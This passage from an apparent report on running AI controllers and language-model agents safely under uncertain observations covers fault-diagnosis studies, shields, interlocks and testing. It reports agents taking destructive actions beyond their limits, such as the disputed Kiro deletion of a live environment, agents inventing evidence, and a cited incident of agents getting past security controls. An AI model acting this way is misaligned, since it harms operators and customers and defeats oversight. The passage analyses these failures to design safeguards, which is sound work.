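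Tools also leave out information. A log search that returns the newest 100 of 40,000 matching lines may show the same harmless warning 100 times and omit the disk error that came before. A search that covers the last 15 minutes by default returns nothing if the only error message appeared 20 minutes ago, just as it would for a healthy system. Every reply should therefore include the period searched, the number of matches and the number shown.

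*Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues, 2026) reviewed work on network and computer operations up to 28 August 2026. It found comparatively strong evidence for language-model agents that retrieve information and diagnose faults with tools, but much less complete evidence for agents that change configurations or run a closed loop, in which the agent acts, checks the result and acts again. Some companies have nevertheless given agents permission to change live systems, as an outage at Amazon described below shows.

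### Six models diagnose cloud faults

*Stalled, Biased, and Confused* (Riddell, Riddell and colleagues, 2026) measured how language models reason about faults when a program has already found the unusual readings. It used two test applications, with one fault injected per case. MicroSS had 152 cases, 24 components and 5 types of fault. Online Boutique, a demonstration web shop, had 148 cases, 60 components and 15 types of fault.

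The researchers converted the raw telemetry into alerts. A metric triggered an alert when it moved more than three standard deviations from its mean, and the alert recorded whether the metric had gone "up" or "down". Error messages, rare log messages and abnormal calls between programs also triggered alerts. Each model had to use these alerts and a map of the system's components and connections to give three ranked explanations, each naming the faulty component, the type of fault and the path by which it had spread.

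The six models were Llama 3.2 (3 billion parameters), Qwen 3 (4 billion and 32 billion), Llama 3.3 (70 billion), Command R+ (104 billion) and a 70-billion version of DeepSeek-R1. All have openly available weights, so a company can run them without sending its data outside. The researchers tried three ways of working:

- In one pass, the model received all the alerts and the whole map, then answered.
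- Step by step, it received the alerts and used tools to explore the map, choosing each query after reading the last reply.
- With a plan first, it wrote a plan of investigation, then carried it out and revised it.

DeepSeek-R1 worked only in one pass because it couldn't call tools. The experiments came to 48,000 runs.

Accuracy was low. The best model, the larger Qwen 3, ranked the correct component and fault type first in 31% of MicroSS cases when it worked in one pass. On Online Boutique, its best result was 3.5%, when it worked step by step. Random guessing would score 2% on MicroSS and 0.1% on Online Boutique.

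Working with tools helped some models and hurt others. The same information was available with or without tools, but with them the model had to retrieve it. On MicroSS, Llama 3.3 gave at least one path that existed on the map in 61% of one-pass runs, 73% of step-by-step runs and 78% of runs with a plan. The smaller Qwen 3 did so in 24% of one-pass runs but only 2% of step-by-step runs. It explored the map in fewer than a quarter of its step-by-step runs on the two applications, so it mostly had to guess the connections.

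The researchers then had another model, GPT-5, look for 16 kinds of reasoning failure in the records of 3,073 runs. Two of them reviewed 30 of these assessments and report strong agreement (a Cohen's kappa of 0.92, where 1 is perfect). Riddell (2026), in *Grounded or Guessing?*, a thesis on the same experiments, gives the share of runs with each failure:

| Failure | Category | One pass | Step by step | Plan first |
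|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence too weak for the claim | General | 85.3% | 85.1% | 69.8% |
| Unsupported claim of cause | General | 83.9% | 72.5% | 60.2% |
| Invented evidence | General | 51.8% | 44.1% | 45.1% |
| Cause placed after its effect | General | 26.3% | 22.6% | 15.8% |
| Self-contradiction | General | 14.6% | 15.4% | 27.9% |
| Logical fallacy | General | 11.6% | 21.4% | 20.2% |
| Early fixation on one explanation | General | 3.5% | 23.8% | 18.0% |
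| One copy of a program blamed without specific evidence | Diagnostic | 37.7% | 29.4% | 24.3% |
| Misread metric | Diagnostic | 31.1% | 27.5% | 30.2% |
| Arbitrary choice of evidence | Diagnostic | 27.9% | 36.2% | 34.3% |
| Component that reported a symptom blamed for it | Diagnostic | 13.5% | 15.4% | 14.2% |
| Arithmetic error | Procedural | 5.2% | 0.9% | 4.7% |
| Excessive speculation | Procedural | 0.3% | 22.2% | 20.9% |
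| Claim kept despite contrary evidence | Procedural | 0.1% | 4.7% | 12.7% |
| Repetition without progress | Procedural | 0.0% | 25.3% | 25.9% |
| Imagined tool reply treated as real | Procedural | 0.0% | 7.1% | 5.6% |

These figures count runs rather than individual statements, so a run with one misread metric in its third explanation counts the same as a run with every metric misread. Requiring three explanations also inflates some of the figures, because models that produced only one or two good explanations often added a weaker third.

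Four failures were associated with the largest drops in accuracy: early fixation, repetition, arbitrary choice of evidence, and keeping a claim despite contrary evidence. Runs with any of them were at least 45% less likely to name the right component or fault type. This is a correlation, and harder cases may cause both the failure and the wrong answer. The models tested were also smaller or older than the best models of late 2026, so the percentages are a poor guide to current systems, but the categories are still a useful checklist for testing those systems.

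### When falling memory use looks like a leak

A misread metric is one whose meaning the model gets wrong. Riddell and colleagues give the example of a model that takes the accurate alert "mem_usage is down" as a sign of a memory leak. Memory use normally rises during a leak, because the program fails to release memory it no longer needs.

The mistake matters once the agent can act. If memory use fell because a network fault had stopped requests from arriving, the servers are healthy and idle. An agent that diagnoses a leak may restart them all without fixing the network fault.

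The right reading depends on what the metric measures. If it were free memory instead of memory in use, "down" would be consistent with a leak. Memory use can also fall after a leak, when the operating system stops and restarts a program that has used too much memory. An agent can recognise this from the restart count and the metric's history, which would show a slow climb and then a sudden drop, but not from the word "down" alone.

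So an agent can reach the same wrong diagnosis by misreading adequate data or by lacking data. As in the first section, the test is whether a competent engineer would have chosen correctly given exactly the same text. An agent that reads "memory in use has fallen" and reports that it is rising needs a clearer description or a better model. An agent asked whether a program leaked memory before it restarted needs the history of its memory use as well as the current reading.

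Riddell and colleagues also withheld one kind of alert at a time to measure the effect. Without metrics, nearly all the models became worse at finding the faulty component, typically by 7 to 15 percentage points. Removing logs hurt identification of the fault type most, by up to 13 points. Removing traces often improved the results, apparently because the traces were numerous and noisy and drew the models' attention away from other connections, such as which machine each program ran on.

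The study doesn't show how much of the low accuracy came from misreading. It compares the models with random guessing, not with engineers given the same alerts, and the alerts left out a lot of information. A metric appeared as "up" whether it was 3.1 or 30 standard deviations above its mean. The alerts included only the first occurrence of a repeated log message for each component, so a model couldn't distinguish an error that happened twice from one that happened 10,000 times.

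### Old evidence and the wrong environment

Companies usually keep the production environment, which serves customers, separate from test or "staging" environments, which engineers can break without much harm. These environments often have nearly identical names and contents. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (He and Yu, 2026) warns that an agent may confuse environments with similar names, or make a change based on cached or outdated metrics. It supports both warnings with examples. Neither danger is among Riddell and colleagues' 16 categories, so the table gives no frequency for either.

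Models placed a cause after its effect in 16% to 26% of runs, even though the alerts included times. When working with tools, models kept a claim that later evidence contradicted in 5% of step-by-step runs and 13% of runs with a plan. In those cases the model had received new data but didn't use it, so adding timestamps alone may not be enough.

He and Yu also describe a hypothetical agent that has to free disk space and finds a directory called "active" on a backup volume. It assumes the name refers to backups still being made and deletes the contents, which are the only copies the company could use to restore its database. The command is valid and the agent has permission to run it. A description such as "restore points for the production database; no other copy exists" would have supplied the missing fact.

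Telemetry that an outsider can write to, such as a log that records text from users' requests, may also mislead an agent.

### The Kiro outage of December 2025

In December 2025 AWS had another outage, which many reports blamed on an AI agent. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to delete and recreate a customer-facing system* summarises the Financial Times' account, which relied on four people familiar with the matter. They said that engineers let Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, change a system that customers used, that the agent decided to "delete and recreate the environment", and that the interruption lasted 13 hours. The Decoder adds that Amazon's AI tools reportedly had the same permissions as a human operator, with no mandatory review by a colleague.

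Amazon disputes this account. It blames user error, specifically a misconfigured role that gave too much access, and says the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or manual action. The interruption affected only Cost Explorer, which shows customers their spending, in one of 39 regions. Amazon says it received no customer inquiries about the interruption, and it has since made peer review mandatory for production access. It also denies the newspaper's claim of a second AWS outage. A spokesperson said Kiro asks for authorisation before acting unless users change the setting, according to PYMNTS's *AWS Denies Report That Service Outage Was Caused by AI Coding Tool*.

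The dispute continued into March 2026. Fortune (2026), citing CNBC, reports that internal documents had listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in a trend of incidents, but that the reference was deleted before the meeting to discuss the incidents. Amazon said that only one of the incidents involved AI and that its cause was unrelated to AI.

The two accounts of the December outage are partly compatible. Excessive permissions explain why the agent could delete the system, but not why it chose to. The agent may have known that the system was live and judged that rebuilding it was acceptable. It may have mistaken the system for a test copy, or it may have had no information about who was using it. A label reading "production" would have corrected only the mistake about a test copy. Amazon's internal report on the cause is not public, according to TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on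 AI tools*. The case is good evidence for limiting permissions, but the public record doesn't establish what Kiro observed or whether it misread anything.

### What each reply should contain

A tool can prevent many misreadings by returning a few more facts with each value. For the memory example, a reply might contain:

| Part of the reply | Example |
|---|---|
| Environment | Production, Frankfurt |
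| Quantity and direction | Memory in use by the checkout program; higher means less memory free |
| Value and unit | 1.2 GB |
| Normal range | 2.8 to 3.6 GB at this hour |
| Recent change | Down 2.0 GB in five minutes |
| Time of measurement | 14:05:00 UTC |
| Coverage | Lowest of 10 copies; all 10 reported |
| Raw data | The query that returns every copy's readings, minute by minute |

**Units, direction and normal range.** The alerts in Riddell and colleagues' study gave the direction, but about 30% of runs still contained a misread metric, so direction alone is not enough. The study didn't test adding units or a normal range. The closest experimental evidence for adding them is from Joo and Kim, whose language models avoided the most plausible error more often when given a written description of the drying plant. In Luo and colleagues' cooling plants, some sensors and limits used different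 units, which is why the reply should include the unit.

The tool should calculate the normal range from a period without the fault. One reading out of ten can never be more than three standard deviations above the mean of all ten, however high it is. In the earlier example of ten cooling branches, the clogged one at 90 °C was exactly three standard deviations above the mean of 45 °C, so a rule that required more than three would have raised no alert.

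**Environment.** The tool should identify the environment from its own connection, not from a label the agent supplies. If the agent supplies a wrong label, the tool will repeat it and seem to confirm the mistake. The program that carries out commands can also check the environment recorded in the evidence and refuse any command aimed at a different one. This recommendation rests on argument, but it takes little effort to follow.

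**Age.** The earlier advice on timestamps and quality flags also applies here, but a reading labeled "30 seconds old" will still carry that label after ten minutes in the agent's context. The tool should give the time of measurement, and the software around the model should supply the current time at every step. In the study by Riddell and colleagues, the larger Qwen 3 took an average of 5 minutes per case when working step by step and nearly 11 with a plan. Command R+ took 27 minutes with a plan. Faster hardware would shorten these times, but an agent that investigates for several minutes may still act on a reading taken before the situation changed.

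Sending all the telemetry at once can hurt the agent's performance, as the experiments that removed traces suggest, but a summary alone can hide the failing unit. A reasonable compromise is to send a short summary that names the worst unit and provide a query that returns the readings behind it. A human reviewer can also check the agent's claims against those readings, which is useful when about half the runs in the study cited evidence that didn't exist.

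The best layout depends on the model. Riddell and colleagues compared a plain list of the system's connections with the same data in JSON, a structured text format. Three models were significantly better at tracing paths with the list, one of them by more than 15 points, but they weren't consistently better at finding the fault. Sorting alerts by time or by component made little consistent difference. A team that changes its model should therefore test its tool replies again, even if the tools haven't changed.

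### Let one program observe and another act

An agent that investigates with a tool that can also change the system may do damage while it is still looking for the cause. Separating the roles prevents this. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AOI*, divide the work among four agents:

- The Observer plans the investigation and decides what to do next, but can't run commands.
- The Probe runs commands that only read.
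- The Executor runs commands that change the system, from an approved list, and can ask the Probe to check the situation first.
- The Compressor removes repeated lines from the replies and summarises the rest for the Observer.

On a benchmark of 86 cloud-operations tasks, this system solved 66.3% within five attempts, compared with 41.9% for the best earlier system. Yang and colleagues credit the separation of reading from writing, but the new system also compresses its replies and manages its memory, so comparing the two complete systems doesn't isolate the separation's effect. Success within five attempts is also a generous measure for live operations, where the first attempt may change the system being operated.

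The design also has a weakness, because the Observer receives only what the Compressor passes on. If the Compressor drops a rare but decisive log line, the Observer can order another search, but the result goes through the same Compressor, which may drop the line again. Letting the Observer read selected lines unaltered would fix this without filling its context.

He and Yu separate the roles in another way. One agent proposes a change and submits the evidence for it. A panel of validators, made up of other language-model agents with read-only access, votes on whether the change is safe. A separate program executes the change only if enough validators approve. On invented scenarios, a single validator approved 18.5% of unsafe changes and the panel approved 0.3%. Median validation time ranged from 1.45 to 4.12 seconds, depending on the level of risk. These results exclude scenarios that the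 researchers classed as ambiguous, where unclear observations may do the most harm.

A panel of validators helps only if its members make different mistakes. If three validators each approved 18.5% of unsafe changes and their errors were independent, all three would approve 0.6% of those changes, compared with 18.5% if they always made the same mistakes. He and Yu therefore require different kinds of model and treat validators from the same model family as likely to fail together. Shared evidence can also make validators fail together. If the first agent queried the wrong environment, validators that read only its evidence will all repeat the error, so they need their own readings from the system the command will change.

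Whoever approves a change, the acting program should take a fresh reading just before making it:

1. The observing agent submits the command, the target, and the readings that justify it.
2. The acting program repeats the important queries on that target.
3. It compares the new values with the submitted ones. If the environment differs or a value has moved beyond a set limit, it cancels the command and returns the new readings.
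4. Otherwise, it carries out the command at once and records the readings it used.

In the AWS failure of October 2025, a program overwrote a new plan with an old one. The failure supports this check, although the program was conventional automation, not a language-model agent. AOI makes the check possible for language-model agents, but its overall score doesn't show how many errors the check prevents.

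### Should agents be on call?

Engineers on call respond to alerts at any hour. Boris Tane, who founded a company to automate this work, argues that agents can now do most of it. Tane proposes that an agent investigate every alert, fix what it can, and page a human only for something new, including the evidence it has gathered. Tane expects most teams won't adopt this approach.

In *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming*, Hochstein (2026) agrees that agents will probably resolve many incidents, but warns that when an agent can't, it may keep trying, make the problem worse, and only then involve a human. That person has to understand both the original fault, which was too difficult for the agent, and everything the agent has changed. The agent might even keep making changes while people are trying to recover the system. Hochstein also thinks agents will become harder to predict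 as they become more capable, and cites an incident in which OpenAI's agents got past security controls in ways a human colleague would not have considered.

A high success rate doesn't settle the disagreement. Suppose downtime costs $10,000 an hour and a human takes an hour to fix each of 100 incidents, for a total of $1 million. An agent fixes 90 of them in six minutes each, which costs $90,000. In nine others, it pages a human after six minutes, and the human takes an hour to fix each one, which costs $99,000. The agent makes the last incident worse. It saves money overall only if that incident costs less than $811,000. With these invented figures, the decision depends on one incident in a hundred, which a short trial could easily miss.

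Tane's proposal also relies on agents recognising when they need help. The study by Riddell and colleagues gives some reason to doubt that they will. In about a quarter of the runs with tools, the agent repeated itself without making progress, and in some it kept claims that the evidence contradicted. Stronger models may do this less often, but the decision to page a human shouldn't depend only on the agent's judgement. A separate program can page someone after a set time, or when a fix hasn't brought the readings back to normal.

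For now, the evidence reviewed by Bilal and colleagues favours a narrower version of Tane's proposal, in which the agent starts investigating and preparing evidence as soon as the alert sounds, but changes to the system require approval and are made in reversible steps. Every change the agent makes should appear on the same timeline as the metrics and logs. A person who joins late can then see which symptoms came before or after the agent's first command, and the agent is less likely to mistake the effects of its own changes for a new fault.

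## Limit what the controller may do when the state is unclear

Even a well-designed controller will sometimes receive readings that fit more than one state. Sensors fail in new ways, an instrument that would remove the ambiguity may be too expensive to justify, and some evidence arrives too late. The designer has to decide in advance what the controller may do while the state is unclear.

### Allow only what every plausible state permits

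The basic rule is to allow an action only if it would be acceptable in every state that is still plausible. Suppose the flow meter on a cooling loop for servers shows low flow. The meter may have frozen, a filter may be partly clogged, or a pipe may be leaking. The controller can carry on, speed up the pump or stop it:

| Action | Frozen meter | Clogged filter | Leaking pipe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carry on | Acceptable | Servers slowly overheat | Room floods |
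| Speed up the pump | Acceptable | Acceptable | Room floods faster |
| Stop the pump | Servers overheat | Servers overheat | Acceptable |

If the controller can rule out a leak, it may speed up the pump. While all three states are plausible, each action is unacceptable in at least one state, so the rule permits no action.

The designer has to plan for that case, or the program will do whatever its code does with an empty list, such as repeat the last command. A moisture sensor under the pipes could show whether there is a leak. A second cooling loop with its own pump and pipes would add an action that is acceptable in all three states. The controller could also move the servers' work to another site first, so that stopping the pump would be harmless.

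"Plausible" needs a cut-off, because hardly any state is impossible. The designer can set a threshold β and allow an action if it is acceptable with at least that probability. Suppose the three states have probabilities of 70%, 25% and 5%, and speeding up the pump is acceptable in the first two. It is then acceptable with probability 95%, so a threshold of 90% allows it but 99% doesn't. The right threshold depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be, as it did for the failing pump.

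### From error rates to permitted actions

A shield is a program that removes actions it can't show to be safe before the controller acts. Many shields assume that the state is known. Scarbro and Mangal (2026), in *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, build one for controllers whose perception makes mistakes, such as a neural network that estimates an aircraft's position from a camera image. It works as follows:

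1. For each true state, list the safe actions, using a model of how the system moves.
2. Test the perception on labelled data. For each true state, count how often it gives each output, and turn each count into an interval. For example, 10 errors in 200 tests give an error rate between 2.4% and 9.0% with 95% confidence.
3. After each action and output, update every belief that is consistent with some error rates inside the intervals, instead of a single belief.
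4. For each action, find the lowest probability of being safe under any of those beliefs. Allow the action if that probability is at least β.
5. If the controller proposes a blocked action, substitute a random permitted one. If none is left, the system is stuck.

Scarbro and Mangal give an example with two states. The probability of state 1 is between 0.4 and 0.6, and the state doesn't change. An output arrives that has a probability of 0.7 to 0.9 in state 1 and 0.2 to 0.4 in state 2. The least favourable combination gives state 1 a new probability of

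(0.4 × 0.7) / (0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.4) = 0.28/0.52 ≈ 0.54

and the most favourable gives 0.87. If an action is safe only in state 1, a threshold of 0.6 blocks it. A shield with a single belief, using the middle of each range, would calculate 0.73 and allow it.

The exact set of beliefs soon becomes too complicated to store, so the program keeps only the highest and lowest probability of each state. These bounds describe a slightly larger set, so the program may block a safe action, but it can't allow one that it would block using the exact set.

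### Results on the runway and obstacle tasks

Scarbro and Mangal tested shields in simulation with a learned policy as the controller. In TaxiNet, an aircraft must stay near the centre line for 20 steps. The model has 16 states and 16 possible outputs, with error rates from real perception data. In the obstacle task, an agent moves across a grid for 25 steps, and the model has 50 states but only three possible outputs. Each figure below comes from 200 runs at the threshold that gave that shield the fewest failures.

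| Task | What the shield uses | Failed | Stuck | Succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TaxiNet | One observation | 8.5% | 91.5% | 0% |
| TaxiNet | A single belief | 35.5% | 15.5% | 49% |
| TaxiNet | A set of beliefs | 25.5% | 21.5% | 53% |
| Obstacle | One observation | 1% | 99% | 0% |
| Obstacle | A single belief | 16% | 52.5% | 31.5% |
| Obstacle | A set of beliefs | 5.5% | 80.5% | 14% |

The shield with one observation had few failures because it blocked nearly everything. Adding history made the controller usable. On the obstacle task, using a set of beliefs instead of a single belief cut failures by about two thirds, but it also cut successes by more than half.

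The advantage on TaxiNet is less certain. Choosing the best of several thresholds favours lucky results, and raising the set-based shield's threshold from 0.90 to 0.95 increased its failures from 25.5% to 34%, although a stricter shield should normally fail less. In a further test, the researchers varied the width of the intervals and chose the most harmful perception errors within them. The lowest failure rates were then 27% for the set of beliefs and 29.5% for the single belief, but the set-based shield got stuck in 19.5% of runs, compared with only 0.5% for the single-belief shield.

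The researchers also tested an older shield that treats every state with a probability above zero as plausible. It got stuck in 91% of TaxiNet runs and 99% of obstacle runs, which shows why the cut-off matters. In a task that involved balancing a pole on a cart, the outputs nearly identified the state, and every shield they could run succeeded at least 97% of the time. The set-based calculation took 83 milliseconds per step on TaxiNet, which would be fast enough for a plant that acts every five minutes. But it was too slow to use on a task with 344 states, and a plant model can easily have more.

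### The conformal alternative

In *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues (2025) get the plausible states directly from the perception network. They use conformal prediction to make the network return a set of positions instead of one. They choose the set size using labelled images held out from training, so that each set contains the true position with a chosen probability, such as 95%. The shield then allows only actions that are safe at every position in the set.

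They tested this on a simulated taxiing robot, using 5,500 camera images. At 95% confidence, the robot completed its task more often than with a shield that trusted the network's single best guess. At 99% and 99.5%, the sets grew and the robot often got stuck, so it completed its task less often than with the simpler shield.

Scarbro and Mangal later compared the conformal shield with their own, using perception data from that simulation. At 99.5% confidence, the conformal shield failed in 12.5% of runs and got stuck in 85.5%. At 95%, it never got stuck but failed in 75%. The set of beliefs failed in 32% and got stuck in 46%, and the single belief succeeded most often, in 38%. The conformal shield used only the current image, so the comparison partly reflects the value of history.

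### What the guarantees assume

The conformal guarantee is an average over all images, and it requires the mix of images in service to match the mix used to calibrate it. Suppose the prediction set contains the true position for 99% of easy images and 59% of hard ones. If one image in ten is hard, the average is 95%. If the controller steers into places where half the images are hard, the average falls to 79%. A shield changes which actions the controller takes and therefore which images it receives. Scarbro and colleagues acknowledge this problem and leave a guarantee for the running system to future work.

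The interval method avoids this problem by measuring error rates separately for each state, so it still works if the controller visits hard states more often than the tests did. But the rates within each state must still hold in service. If all the test images showed clear weather, the intervals don't cover fog. The method also assumes an exact model of the system's movement and independent errors, so its results will be unreliable if a dirty lens keeps causing the same error.

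More states and outputs also require more data. TaxiNet has 256 combinations of state and output. If each combination has its own 95% confidence interval, as many as 13 of the intervals could be wrong on average. To be 95% sure that all of them hold, the designer can allow each one only about a 0.02% chance of being wrong, which makes the intervals wider and the shield more cautious.

Even when every assumption holds, the safety guarantee weakens over time. If each allowed action is safe with a probability of at least β, the guaranteed probability of staying safe for H steps is β^H. For β = 0.95 and 20 steps, that is 36%. The set-based shield avoided failure in 66% of TaxiNet runs at that threshold. A controller that acts every five minutes makes 288 decisions a day, and guaranteeing 99% safety for one day would require a β of about 0.99997. A shield of this kind therefore needs a fallback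 for continuous operation.

### Hand control back to conventional logic

The cooling trials by DeepMind, Google and Trane show how this can work in real buildings. Luo and colleagues alternated daily between their learned controller and Trane's fixed rules. They left out the two hours after each handover and compared hours with similar outdoor temperatures and cooling loads. The learned controller used about 9% and 13% less energy at the two sites, and saved the most in cool weather and at low load. It kept readings within their limits about as often as the fixed rules did.

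The controller had to respect 59 limits on its own commands, which a program could check exactly. The program could only predict whether future readings, such as water temperature, would stay within their limits. Ten neural networks, trained from different starting points, each predicted the highest or lowest value that a reading would reach in the next 15 minutes. The program added a margin of one standard deviation of the ten predictions and discarded any action whose predicted readings, with that margin, would cross a limit.

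Suppose the limit is 45 °F, and the controller compares it with each action's mean prediction plus one standard deviation. An action with a mean of 44.6 °F and a standard deviation of 0.3 °F passes, at 44.9 °F. Another with a mean of 44.5 °F and a standard deviation of 0.8 °F fails, at 45.3 °F. The second has a lower mean, but the networks' predictions for it vary more, usually because the training data contain few similar cases. This margin doesn't protect against a false reading, because all ten networks receive the same reading and can make similar wrong predictions.

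If no action passed, control went back to the fixed rules. This happened because some of the limits people had written contradicted each other, and the researchers worked with Trane to correct them. Control also went back if a reading broke its limit by more than a set tolerance, and staff at either company could switch the learned controller off at any time. After a manual switch-off, Trane had to switch it on again by hand, which kept the plant from switching repeatedly between controllers.

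The trials were too short to show how much each safety measure contributed. Fixed rules are a good fallback only if the doubt comes from the learned controller. If it comes from a broken sensor that the rules also use, switching to them won't fix the problem. The rules may also take over when the plant is in a condition they would never have produced, so a designer should check that they can recover from it.

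### Interlocks

An interlock is a separate device or program that blocks or stops an action when a limit is reached, whatever the controller commands. It needs its own sensor, a direct way to cut off the machine, and a limit that the controller can't change. The sensor also needs to be in the right place, which Taum Sauk's backup probes were not.

For a language-model agent, the equivalent of an interlock is a program between the agent and the plant that blocks forbidden commands. A sentence in the agent's instructions is not enough, because the agent may misread or ignore it. The controller should also receive a clear signal when an interlock acts. Otherwise, an agent that finds a pump stopped may treat the stop as a fault and keep trying to restart the pump.

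### Small actions that reveal the state

The controller can sometimes learn more about the state by making a small change. In the low-flow example, it could slow the pump by 5% for one minute. Suppose a working meter shows the change 95% of the time and a frozen one never does. If the reading stays the same, the probability of a leak falls from 5% to about 0.3%, and the controller may speed up the pump. If the reading drops, the meter works and the probability of a leak rises to about 17%. At a threshold of 0.9, the shield should then block the faster pump speed.

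A probe is an action, so it must be acceptable in every plausible state. A minute of slightly weaker cooling meets that condition, but stopping the pump does not. The system's response must also be fast and large enough to measure, which rules out quick tests in a plant as slow as Joo and Kim's test chamber.

Luo and colleagues' controller also ran experiments, but to learn how the plant responds in general rather than to identify its current state. In 5% of decisions, or about 14 a day, it chose from the actions that had passed the checks and tried a promising one for which its networks' predictions differed. The same limits on risk apply to both kinds of experiment.

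### A second reading, or a person

The controller should have to take a second, different kind of reading before an action that is hard to undo. For example, an agent about to delete a cloud environment could read the environment's label and also check for live network traffic. The designer also has to specify what the controller does if the two readings disagree, which will usually be to leave the system as it is.

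An action can be hard to undo for only a limited time. In the cooling trials, for example, stopping a chiller meant relying on the others for up to two hours. The learned controller predicted only 15 minutes ahead, so Luo and colleagues left this decision to hand-written rules.

Asking a person helps only if that person can learn something the controller can't, for example by looking at the pump. The request should list the plausible states and the check that would distinguish them. It also needs a deadline and a default action, because the person may not answer in time. Frequent requests will wear people out. If a plant controller acting every five minutes got stuck as often as the set-based shield did on TaxiNet, it would ask for help three or four times a day.

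### When stopping is the dangerous choice

These limits make the controller more cautious, which can also cause damage. Stopping a pump can overheat the machines it cools, and repeated stops and starts wear equipment out. In the AWS disruption of October 2025, an automatic failover removed healthy servers from service. "Stuck" and "failed" are separate outcomes in the shield experiments, but an aircraft that stops on a runway in use may be in serious danger.

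The TaxiNet results show how much the cost of stopping matters. Let a failed run cost 1, a stuck run cost s, and a successful run cost nothing. The expected cost per run is then:

set of beliefs: 0.255 + 0.215s  single belief: 0.36 + 0.01s  staying parked: s

The figures for the single belief are for a threshold of 0.90, where it failed in 36% of runs and got stuck in 1%. The last figure assumes that staying parked is as bad as getting stuck. Parking is the best choice if s is below about 0.32, the set of beliefs is best between 0.32 and 0.51, and the single belief is best above that. As long as getting stuck is less bad than failing, leaving the aircraft parked would be better than using the shield with one observation, which completed no runs and still failed in 8.5% of them.

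A controller that is unsure of the state can sometimes act more cautiously instead of stopping or carrying on as normal. Miao and colleagues tested a simulated car that acts on the riskiest state consistent with its camera reading, using 54 combinations of road, weather and steering program. Without this correction, the car left its lane or hit the vehicle ahead in 45 of them, all in bad weather. The correction prevented this in 33 of the 45, and the trips took only 2.8% longer on average than with perfect perception. In the other 12, the car's set of plausible states did not include the true one.

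This works if an action that is safe in the riskiest state is also safe in the others, as braking for the nearest possible car usually is. It doesn't work for the low-flow example, where a leak and a clogged filter need opposite actions. A reservoir on a flooding river has the same problem if it may be either nearly full or nearly empty.

### Choose a fallback for each critical state

A single emergency stop for the whole plant is therefore rarely enough. For each row in the table of critical states, the designer can list the states that would still be plausible when the fallback starts, and check the fallback in each one, including the case where nothing was wrong. The fallback must not depend on the reading that caused the doubt. It also needs a time limit, because a condition that is safe for ten minutes may not be safe overnight. Applied to some of the installations discussed so far,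 this might give:

| Doubt | Harm from simply stopping | Fallback | What it relies on | How long it can last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level of a closed storage reservoir | Lost electricity sales | Stop pumping and generating | A pump cut-off that doesn't use the level reading | Days |
| Level of a river reservoir in a flood | Water keeps rising behind closed gates | Release as much water as flows in, and call an operator | Inflow gauge and gate positions | Until the inflow exceeds what the gates can release |
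| Coolant flow to servers | Servers overheat | Switch to the second loop and move work away | A separate pump, pipes and power supply | As long as the second loop can carry the load |
| Many servers failing health checks at once | Healthy capacity disappears | Keep most servers in service and limit removals | A count of servers already removed | Until an engineer has checked the health-check system |
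| Which environment a language-model agent is changing | A delayed repair | Refuse changes but allow reading | Permissions that the agent can't alter | Until a person confirms the target |

Releasing as much water as flows in keeps the reservoir at its present level, whatever that is. This fallback is acceptable if the reservoir is nearly full or nearly empty, but not if water is already going over the dam. If overflow is still plausible, the designer needs a separate overflow sensor or a spillway that works without any controller.

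## Test the observations before release and watch them in service

A fallback is useful only if something detects that the state is in doubt. Whoever approves a controller needs evidence that its observations will reveal each critical state in time, and a plan for keeping that true after release. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), guidance from nine government agencies in seven countries, recommends testing first on equipment built for testing, then on realistic systems with real hardware attached, and only then in production. The four kinds of test below are likewise ordered from the cheapest to the closest to live operation.

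### Replay past incidents

In a replay, engineers take the raw readings recorded during an incident, apply the proposed averaging, scaling and delays, and run the controller on the result.

Testing and monitoring can reveal faults like those at the Buncefield oil depot in England, which used conventional automation with human supervisors. On 11 December 2005, three days before the Taum Sauk breach, a petrol tank overflowed and the vapour exploded, injuring more than 40 people. According to the COMAH Competent Authority's *Buncefield*, the British regulators' report, the level display stopped rising at 03:05 while the tank went on filling. All three level alarms relied on that reading, so none could sound. A separate high-level switch should have closed the valves, but it was inoperable, and petrol began to spill at 05:37.

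If engineers replayed the night with the level reading alone, every controller would fail, because from 03:05 the display showed what it would for a half-filled tank at rest. Adding the inflow reading would distinguish the filling tank from one at rest. Process Engineering's *Buncefield blast linked to faulty controls* (2006) reports an inflow of 550 cubic metres an hour, so about 92 cubic metres, or 1.5% of the tank's capacity, entered every ten minutes. An alarm for ten minutes of inflow without a rise in level would have sounded at about 03:15, more than two hours before the spill. The replay must use only readings that the controller will receive in service, though, and Buncefield's staff lacked easy access to good information about incoming fuel.

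A controller fails the replay if it doesn't choose an acceptable action in time for it to have helped. Engineers should set that deadline before the replay. A pass covers only the first decision that differs from the record, because the rest of the record reflects what somebody else did. The designers may also have tuned the controller to famous incidents, so the approver should withhold one or two incidents from them.

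A transcript of an incident is not enough to test a language-model agent, because the agent chooses its own queries. The test system must be able to answer any query as the telemetry would have answered it at that point in the incident, without using data recorded later. The agent may also respond differently to the same input, so testers need to replay each incident many times.

### Simulate critical and harmless pairs

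Engineers next test each pair in the table of critical pairs. They put the simulator into the critical state, then into its harmless lookalike, and keep the weather, load and random noise identical, so any difference in the observations comes from the state. Saad Saoud used the same technique, called common random numbers, to compare controllers.

The controller fails the test if it gives both states the same command when they need different ones, or separates them too late. A pass is meaningful only if the simulator represents both states correctly. Lademann and colleagues report that the simulator for the Darmstadt heating network matched measured electricity to within 6% and gas to within 5% over two days. The learned policy's shortfall in supply temperature was still almost four times as large on the real network as in simulation. Accurate totals are therefore weak evidence that a simulator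 reproduces the readings in one critical state. Where it is safe, engineers can check the simulator by creating a mild version of the fault on the plant, such as a partly closed valve.

### Inject sensor faults

Engineers should inject each fault as close to the sensor as they can, so that it passes through the same gateways, filters and formulas as a real one. They should also inject it while the plant is in or approaching a critical state, because a fault such as a frozen level gauge does no harm while the tank is idle.

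| Fault | How to inject it | What counts as failure | What a pass leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offset | Add a constant in each direction and increase it until the controller acts wrongly | It acts wrongly at an error the sensor could plausibly have | One cause that shifts several sensors |
| Drift | Add an error that grows over days | The controller goes wrong before any check raises an alarm | Slower drift than the test covered |
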